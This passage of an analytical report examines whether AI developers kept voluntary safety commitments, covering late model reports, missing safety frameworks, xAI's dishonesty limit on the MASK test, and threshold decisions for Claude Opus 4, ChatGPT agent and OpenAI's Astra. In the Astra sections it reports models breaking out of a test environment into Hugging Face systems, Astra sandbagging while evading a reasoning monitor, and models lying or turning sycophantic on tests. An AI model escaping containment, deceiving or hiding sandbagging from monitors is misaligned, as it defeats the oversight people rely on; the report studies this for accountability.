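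Kahn and Nolan point out that the risks OpenAI found in GPT-4o were all below the level that would have prevented its release, but that outsiders could not know whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. GPT-4.1 seems unlikely to have crossed it, because OpenAI judged that even o3 fell short of its High threshold. But a safety report also covers how well a model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, and a model less capable than o3 can be worse at both.

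Two days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a full system card dated the day of the launch (OpenAI, 2025), so it was able to publish a report on time that week.

### Grok 4

Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported on 10 July that Grok 4 was available immediately and that xAI claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4 was therefore a frontier model by xAI's own account. xAI released it without a safety report, although the company had committed at Seoul to public reporting.

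Nolan (2025) says in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that earlier Grok models had also come out without published safety tests, and that xAI did not respond when asked whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, said, without giving results, that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether the tests had shown that the model needed more safeguards. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes similar criticism from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who noted that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such reports. Marks's question was a good one, even though both critics worked for competitors and OpenAI had skipped a report of its own in April.

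xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, partly answered it. On a test of practical virology, the consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It did not say when. If the filters were in place on launch day, users were better protected than critics feared, but if xAI added them in August, the public had about six weeks of access to a model with expert-level virology skills and weaker protection.

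The publication date is also slightly uncertain, because TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online after the date on it.

xAI has published cards more regularly since then, including one for Grok 4 Fast and, that November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). They don't always arrive with the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the model as already available in the company's apps. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected its results on four tests, including those on self-harm and honesty, five days after the card's original date.

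### Deep Think in February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computing power on each answer. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement, the upgrade was available to Ultra plan subscribers and selected API users. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

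The watchdog group The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google had published those evaluations in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, Google added that further safety tests had shown the upgrade was fit for release.

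Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the upgrade, and this time it published a card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation, which supports the inference but doesn't prove it. Some of the jump in the score must have come from the extra computing power.

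Google's framework may apply whether or not the underlying model was new. It calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles would seem to qualify. Google says it ran extra tests, so it may have met that requirement, but it did not publish the results at launch. If Gallagher is right about the model, the White House promise also called for a report, and subscribers used a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to evaluations of the previous one.

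Google was able to document an earlier Deep Think, a specialised mode for a limited audience, on time. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, which was the day Ultra subscribers got access, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Gemini (Google)*. By 2026 Google had not ended the practice of releasing models before their safety reports, but the delay was shorter than with Gemini 2.5 Pro and affected far fewer people.

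### Does a delay of a few weeks matter?

A company can reasonably argue that it does not need to publish a safety report when it releases a model. It has tested the model itself, and because the model runs on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw access if a problem emerges. An early version may change so quickly that a long report would soon be outdated. A strict release-day deadline could also make staff rush the tests or spend time on paperwork instead of fixing faults.

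These are good reasons to finish a long report later, but not to publish nothing. A company that has completed its tests could release a two-page summary with the main results, its safeguards and the names of the outside testers, and add the rest within a month. If it cannot write even that, people may reasonably ask whether it has finished testing.

A late report also makes it harder for outside experts to get problems fixed. Suppose a virologist reads the report and notices that the company tested only its model's textbook knowledge and not whether it can help with laboratory work. If the report came out on launch day, the company could limit access while it ran the missing test. Six weeks later, businesses may have built products on the model, and limiting access would be much more disruptive. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept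 a car or plane whose maker planned to look into safety after selling it. Her comparison is a little unfair to companies that tested first and published later, but their customers had no way to tell whether they had tested.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card, but critics found the card about as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's lack of detail was in one way more serious, because anyone could download Llama 4's weights, and Meta could not add a filter to those copies if someone later discovered a danger.

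### Haste, or a convenient reading of the promise?

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep research | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | Deep Think upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less information than promised? | Yes on government testing, and results came late | Results came late | Depends on the meaning of "frontier" | Yes, until the card | Yes, if it was a new model |
| Timing | At release | At release | At release | At release | At release |
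| Company's reason | "Experimental" release | Limited release | Not a frontier model | None | Same underlying model |
| Openly disclosed? | Only when reporters asked | Yes, when asked | Yes | No | Only when asked |
| Anything in exchange? | Longer reports later | More tests before the wider release | Nothing comparable | A card later | Further tests, unpublished at launch |
| Likely saving | Little if tests were complete, perhaps weeks if not | Perhaps three weeks | The work of a report | Unknown | Perhaps a week |

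None of the companies named a rival as its reason. Bankston blamed a "competitive rush", and Wachter thought the pressure to be first had grown. Google said on X that it wanted its most intelligent model in more people's hands "asap". Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI rushed out deep research to draw attention away from DeepSeek's R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model, but he stressed that nobody had confirmed this. Nolan and Kahn also pointed to the new Trump administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, put growth ahead of safety at the Paris summit. Four of the five releases came in the first seven months of that administration, so the timing fits the political explanation about as well as the competitive one.

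Competition and politics cannot explain why the same company published one report on time and another late or not at all. OpenAI declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1 but published one for o3 two days later, when it faced the same rivals and the same government. In both of OpenAI's cases, the company had decided in advance which releases its promise covered, and it interpreted the promise narrowly each time. The promise's loose wording made this possible, and competition may have made the narrow interpretation attractive, though there is no direct evidence that it did. With Grok 4, xAI had no established practice of publishing reports and gave no reason, so disorganisation or indifference is at least as likely an explanation as haste.

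Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most plausible case of race pressure, but only if Google had not finished its tests by launch. Holding back the model for another 22 or 34 days while it led the benchmarks would have been expensive. If Google already had the results, publishing a summary would have taken perhaps a few days of work and need not have delayed the launch, so competition would hardly explain why it published nothing. The dates of the dangerous-capability tests would largely settle which was the case.

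## Missed deadlines for publishing a safety framework

At the Seoul summit, the companies set a deadline for their safety frameworks, though not for their model reports. The frameworks were due by the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, six of them in February 2025. Few of the other eight are close to the frontier of AI development.

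### Twelve published, eight missing

| Signatory | Signed | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 |
| Magic | February 2025 | 2024 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 |
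| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | None, only a summary of existing practices |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | None for severe risks, only one for AI on devices |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None |
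| Zhipu.ai | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None |
| 01.ai | February 2025 | None |

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that have published nothing. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because each published a document but not a framework for severe risks. Counting those two, eight signatories lack such a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted the same eight in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

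Hardly any of the companies that missed the deadline published a framework afterwards. METR listed twelve companies with policies in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. MiniMax and 01.ai signed only three days before the summit, which left them little time to meet the deadline, but they had still published nothing ten months later. Nvidia signed at the same time and published a document within weeks.

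The latest check, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), examined only seven of the signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which also calls for a safety framework, so it may have written one that only regulators have seen, but that would not satisfy a promise to publish.

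### What The Midas Project graded

Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the sixteen original signatories. It checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitment. Publishing a document called a safety framework was not enough, because the Seoul text also specifies what a framework must contain.

Ten of the sixteen companies failed, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group also found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

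These figures look worse than METR's because METR counts documents, while The Midas Project judged their contents. Six of the sixteen companies The Midas Project graded have no framework on METR's list. They are probably the six that got an F, though the announcement does not name them. If so, the other four companies that failed, including Meta and xAI, had published incomplete frameworks. That would mean ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by the time of the review, but only six had done everything they promised.

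The grades are one campaigning group's opinion. They combine the quality of the written commitments with the available evidence that companies carried them out, so a reader cannot tell from a D which of the two was poor. The review also left out the four companies that had just joined. Its criticism of vague commitments has held up, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined all twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them.

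### xAI's draft and its blanks

xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. It proposed to test its models on six sets of questions and tasks about biology and hacking, but left every limit blank. For a test of practical virology, for instance, the limit was "X%", with 15% as an example. The company said it would choose the tests and set the limits in a future version. It also acknowledged that its plans for preventing loss of control were not fully developed.

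The draft xAI published would apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered no model that existed at the time.

Four of the six example limits in xAI's draft were below scores that existing models had already achieved. For a test of hazardous biological knowledge, xAI suggested a limit of 65%, though its own table listed GPT-4's score as 82%. The draft is ambiguous about whether the limits applied to a model's raw ability or to its performance with safeguards switched on. xAI could hardly have released a competitive model without exceeding the limits if they applied to raw ability, but they were achievable with safeguards on.

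xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the company had missed the date, as The Midas Project had pointed out. xAI had also posted the draft again on 20 February with the same promise, but it missed that later date too. The finished policy is dated 20 August, 102 days after 10 May and more than six months after the Paris summit. In between, xAI released Grok 4.

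### The 50% limit

In the August policy, xAI required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when someone gives it a reason to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers then ask the model again without the role. If it says yes to the tourist but no the second time, it has lied.

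Stein-Perlman, who wrote the critique, called the 50% limit "very silly". As with OpenAI's framework, he objected that a dangerous model could behave well only when tested, and so might do very well on MASK. He also thought 50% was far too high, especially since evasive answers do not count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied 63% of the time, was honest 14% of the time, and dodged most of the remaining questions.

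The finished policy was also looser than the draft in places. xAI dropped the example limits for biology and hacking. The February draft said safeguards were adequate "only if" a model's scores were within the stated thresholds, whereas the August policy says the need for some safeguards "may depend" on the scores. The draft also said xAI would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. Under the August policy, xAI may do so if it decides this is warranted.

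Six days after the date on the policy, xAI published the card for its next model, a coding assistant. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "pose serious concerns". Earlier in the card, xAI says that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running most of the same tests as for Grok 4.

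Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a coding agent, which acts on computer systems, than with a chatbot. xAI could have replied that the card showed the model was weaker than Grok 4 at hacking and biology, and so less able to do harm. The August policy also allowed releases whose benefits outweighed the risk found by one test, but xAI did not cite that exception or mention the limit. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* treats the release as a violation, which is the natural reading because xAI had made the limit a condition of deployment and had not exempted coding models.

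The interval was so short that xAI probably cannot claim it didn't know the result. It must have been close to finishing the model when it published the policy, and it could have written a separate limit for coding models. Either the people responsible for the policy did not coordinate with those responsible for the release, or nobody at xAI considered the limit binding.

Later models came close to the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the dishonesty rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that doesn't. Both versions passed, but on a test of 1,000 questions, for example, chance could easily move a score by three percentage points, so 49% is not clear evidence that the true rate was below half. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who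 are wrong, rose from 7% to 19% and 23%, respectively. xAI's policy had listed sycophancy as a risk but set no limit for it.

### From a legal duty to no number at all

| Version | Numerical limits | What a model must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Blank, with examples | Score within limits that xAI had yet to set |
| August 2025 | Under 1 in 20 restricted answers, under 1 in 2 on MASK | Meet both limits, with room for exceptions |
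| December 2025 | The same two | The same |
| June 2026 | None | Pose a risk that xAI judges acceptable |

xAI rewrote the policy in December 2025 to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. It kept both limits and lowered its definition of a catastrophe from more than a hundred deaths to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, following the law. When the law took effect in January 2026, the 50% limit became more than a voluntary promise, and a repeat of the coding model's release could have brought a fine.

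In the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI replaced both numerical thresholds with a general judgement about whether a model's risks are acceptable. It did not explain the removal in the new text, although under the Seoul commitments companies should give public reasons for changing their approach. In both 2025 versions, xAI had said it planned to add more thresholds.

The new framework is better in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and commits xAI to stop development as well as release if it finds the risk unacceptable. xAI's earlier policy had no condition for halting development, according to METR's comparison. The new version follows the terms of the European code, which calls for companies to define measurable risk levels. xAI refers to such levels but does not publish them. It still reports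 results from MASK or a revised version of the test, but no longer publishes a maximum acceptable score.

When xAI dropped its flawed limit, the public lost the only number on loss of control that it could hold the company to. Anyone who read the coding model's card could see that xAI had broken that limit. Dropping it could have been a refinement if xAI had replaced it with a better measure that outsiders could check.

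### Why eight companies never published

Competition does not seem to have caused the missing frameworks. If it had, the companies closest to the frontier should have been the most likely to miss the deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all met it, and xAI at least produced a draft. Writing a framework also doesn't by itself delay development, because a few employees can draft one while everyone else continues to build models, and the company chooses how strict to make it.

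Some of the eight may have thought they had no models that needed a framework. The Seoul commitments concern models that match or exceed the most capable ones, and IBM and Samsung sell AI products but don't compete to build the most capable general-purpose model. This explains a short framework better than a missing one, because Naver and G42 were not at the frontier either and both published frameworks. METR has also written a sample framework for companies whose models are not yet that advanced.

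Companies that failed to publish also faced almost no consequences. They had received good publicity when they signed, and nobody was responsible for checking what they did next. UK officials recorded the four new signatories in the update log of the government's page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, but did not record there who met the deadline three days later. Non-profits with small audiences did that work, and journalists wrote mostly about the famous companies. Two of the eleven signatories based in the United States failed to publish, compared with six of the nine based elsewhere. The difference may reflect closer attention to American companies, since most of the watchdogs and reporters who follow these promises are American or write in English, but the foreign companies also tend to be smaller.

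The three Chinese signatories had another reason to give the Seoul promise little priority. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that seventeen Chinese developers had recently made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments at home. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai leaves the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. The institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down such risks and sometimes dismiss them, so the company may not have believed that a safety framework was worth writing.

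Race pressure may still explain the missing frameworks from Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax, which compete to build strong models with far less money than the American leaders. Several of the eight companies also let anyone download their models. Promising to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would be awkward for them, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But Meta and Nvidia also release downloadable models, and both published frameworks. No public statement links any of the eight missing frameworks to a rival.

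xAI is the best candidate for race pressure among the late publishers, since it was trying to overtake the leaders throughout the delay. Its lateness may also have had practical consequences. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July, and for a time after the August policy appeared it still gave instructions for making a nerve agent. A finished policy in May, with the same limit on restricted answers, should have forced xAI to fix this before release. Still, the company had only a few safety staff, gave no reason for the delay and had struggled to finish even the easy parts of the draft. Neglect explains this at least as well as a decision to gain time on a rival.

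### On time but empty

xAI published a draft framework in February, by the deadline set at Seoul, but did not set the thresholds it had committed to. A company that published a full framework in May would have missed only the deadline. In a count of published frameworks, xAI's draft counts the same as a complete policy.

Counting published frameworks can make a leading company look more faithful to its safety commitments than it is. Competition to release models gives such a company little reason to publish a framework late, but some reason to publish one that will never delay a release. Meta, for example, promised to protect dangerous models against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". When a framework is late, models released in the meantime lack its protection, as happened with Grok 4. If the framework contains no firm limits, every model released under it lacks that protection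 too.

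## What companies did when a model reached a threshold

A company has to do little under its safety framework until a model reaches one of the thresholds. It must then add safeguards or hold the model back. In May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to models that might have been able to help a novice make a biological weapon. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, the first model it has rated Critical, but a plain reading of its framework called for more. Hermle and Leicht had expected companies to discard their rules when a model reached a threshold, and both companies did better than that.

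### Anthropic switches on ASL-3

Anthropic decided to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It had judged the model far enough below the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but the model had improved on some biological tasks. It also decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next top model whether or not that model reached the threshold, so that it could find and fix faults in the safeguards early.

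Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found its performance qualitatively different from any earlier model's. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them as a precaution when it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that they were unnecessary.

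The decision was less voluntary than the word "precaution" implies. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the rule in its policy worked as intended and required it to apply ASL-3 or postpone the release.

The main new safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described three kinds of use: forbidden, clearly harmless, and permissible but close to dangerous material. It then generated sample conversations of each kind.

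Experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, so an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. The classifiers are therefore meant to stop universal jailbreaks more than single answers such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report such jailbreaks, and slower monitoring systems look for any that the classifiers missed. When Anthropic learns of one, it uses a language model to write many variations and trains a classifier to block them all. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

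At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic said it was considering extending the classifiers to those weapons. It exempts some vetted users from certain blocks, because legitimate researchers may need answers that would be risky to give to everyone.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Employees must give a reason for needing access to the weights and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These rules also hinder some of the insiders whom Anthropic had excluded from the standard eight days earlier, which makes it a little more likely that Anthropic excluded them to correct a promise it had worded too broadly. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up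 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish the speed.

These safeguards were probably only a small burden. The classifiers use what Anthropic calls moderate extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, though its report gives no figure for either. In its policy, Anthropic had expected 5–10% of employees to work on security. The actual share was 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" jobs. Anthropic reported no delay to Opus 4.

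Anthropic followed the version of its rule in force at the time. Its early start is good evidence that the framework influenced the company's plans. But the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model to wait for them.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. In June 2025, it had announced that it was preparing for models at its High threshold in biology, and admitted that its assessments relied on assumptions that were hard to test. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, carry out research and use a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as having reached the High threshold.

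Some test results supported the decision. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. A ten-question test is weak evidence on its own, but a company that waited for proof might have to run a long laboratory trial while people were already using the product.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse risky biology requests that could also have a peaceful purpose. It constantly ran classifiers and a reasoning model to catch dangerous answers that got through, and set up a process for acting against the accounts responsible. Its framework also required stronger protection of the model's weights, but outsiders can do little to check that protection.

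OpenAI had more freedom here than Anthropic. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group does not have to assume the worst when the evidence is unclear, so it could have concluded that the agent fell short of High. OpenAI was more cautious than the framework required and classified the agent as High. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, praised OpenAI for doing so without definitive evidence.

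Before this rating, OpenAI's case that its models were safe had relied on their own limitations, but for ChatGPT agent it had to rely on safeguards. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for GPT-5, according to that model's system card, and still treated its models as High in biology in September 2026. The later decisions probably took less work, since a company can reuse most of its safeguards from one model to the next.

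Fortune (2025) noted that the launch came amid growing competition to build such agents. OpenAI still applied the stricter rule, but there is no sign that the rule delayed the launch.

### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI's framework restricted Astra's development as well as its release. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

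| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| After the breach | Paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Warned that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
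| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned training run was on hold and that it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run, apparently the same one |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra and its system card |

OpenAI reacted quickly at first. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tested Astra for a few days and reached its preliminary conclusion the night before the public warning. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

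OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but no technical guidance. After 29 hours, the model had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

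The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use that result to argue for the lower rating, though it could have.

### How much of the pause was due to Hugging Face?

OpenAI's two-week training pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face breach, and it probably began before OpenAI had any reason to apply its Critical rule. The pause is easy to confuse with the company's slowdown over Astra, because OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in a post about both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and the early results from Astra as joint reasons for the company's new measures. But in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says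 it paused training after the breach to make its training systems more secure, and the system card places the first security measures before the discovery that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI agents using a model other than Astra broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated it, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The framework's rule on misalignment safeguards applied to wide internal use and did not clearly cover tests.

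The pause on Astra work that did not meet the new security rules was more closely linked to the framework. OpenAI announced it with the warning of 7 August, and a significant number of tasks were still on hold eleven days later. The delay to the largest training run is harder to attribute, because both events had made it more urgent to set higher safety and security standards for the training environment, and OpenAI held the run back until it had done so. That run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not in itself delay the model that OpenAI released in September.

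Axios reported that OpenAI denied simply reacting to the breach and described the measures as part of a broader tightening. That may be true of the measures as a whole, but the two weeks of training it gave up, the most quoted sacrifice, are weak evidence that OpenAI stopped because of the framework.

### Did OpenAI follow its Critical rule?

The halt in OpenAI's 2025 framework was to last until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it needed that rule.

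The update did not come in time. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the framework would "evolve", then rated and released Astra under the existing version. No new version appears to have come out by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 was not the expected update, since OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Missing the update was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make one. But the update was the natural place to explain what would end a halt.

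OpenAI also does not seem to have published a separate Critical standard first. The closest thing is a passage in *Path to Astra*, published on the day of the rating. *Path to Astra* requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and to quickly detect and contain serious harm the model might cause on its own, including during development. These aims are sensible, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough. OpenAI may have had a more exact internal standard, which the framework did not require it to publish.

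Whether OpenAI broke the halt rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI did not have to halt, because by then it had safeguards it considered adequate. But under that interpretation, a company could postpone a halt by delaying the rating.

If the rule applied from the warning on 7 August, OpenAI complied only in part. It paused work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest, including smaller training runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development as its framework required, but the framework used the word "halt". OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced that day were the standard, so work that met them could continue. But it was still raising its standards for the largest runs later that month, which suggests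 that the standard was incomplete.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not stopping every run. It used some of the smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, and a complete halt might have delayed that work. A better rule would have exempted safety testing explicitly. The existing rule called for a halt, but OpenAI paused only some runs and did not explain how this complied.

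### The safeguards on release

OpenAI strengthened several protections before release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking features at first. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a trial exploit (code that proves a flaw is real) with standard access, and 92% with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

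OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested. The monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. But they can't automatically stop some requests that customers send through their own software, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitors intervene.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face breach by giving it very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests run without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of failures does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

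When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This matters because OpenAI relies on tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. However, Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's tests generally found it better behaved than its predecessor.

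The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing whether the model could do so while working as an agent. OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the institute to finish. No rule required it to wait, and its Safety Advisory Group and leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI had just underestimated another model, which was a good reason to allow more time.

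### Restraint while rivals continued

| Model | What the rule required | What the company did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Applied ASL-3 at release, after narrowing its security standard | Followed, as revised |
| ChatGPT agent | Safeguards and stronger security before release, if High | Treated the model as High without definitive evidence | Followed, as far as outsiders can tell |
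| Astra | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and adequate safeguards during development | Paused some of the work and strengthened safeguards before release | Followed in part, with the halt reinterpreted |

Astra is the strongest evidence that voluntary frameworks can constrain companies. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI accepted these burdens while preparing, as Axios reported, for an expected initial public offering. It slowed down even though Anthropic decided to continue.

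OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides the framework. The breach had embarrassed the company, and a model that can break into well-protected systems is also a danger to its maker. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts restraint in such conditions even without a promise. Several senior safety staff had also recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The framework probably helped by settling in advance what counted as alarming, which made it harder to treat Astra's results as just another good score.

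The delays were also short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its warning. Neither company had to choose between abandoning a model and releasing it without safeguards it considered adequate, so these cases provide little evidence about a pause of a year or more. Anthropic thought its higher thresholds might require such a pause, and dropped its pause commitment before they did. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to check that their models are aligned.

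The three cases are also not a fair sample of what happens at a threshold. Outsiders learn when a company declares a model dangerous, but seldom when it narrowly decides that a model is not. And in August 2025, xAI released its coding model with a dishonesty rate well above the limit the company had just published.

The next threshold an OpenAI model reaches may be in biology. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four of the company's current tests for Critical biological ability, but OpenAI has begun preparing for models that will reach that level. The framework calls for the same halt for biology, and OpenAI has not yet published the conditions for ending it.

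## What systematic scoring shows

The episodes described so far became known because something went wrong or a company announced a change, so they cannot show how common such lapses are. Several groups have scored many companies by the same criteria. Depending on the study, a score may measure how much a company promised, whether it kept the promise, or whether the promise weakened over time. A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others, because a company can ignore an excellent framework or fully follow a poor one.

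### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

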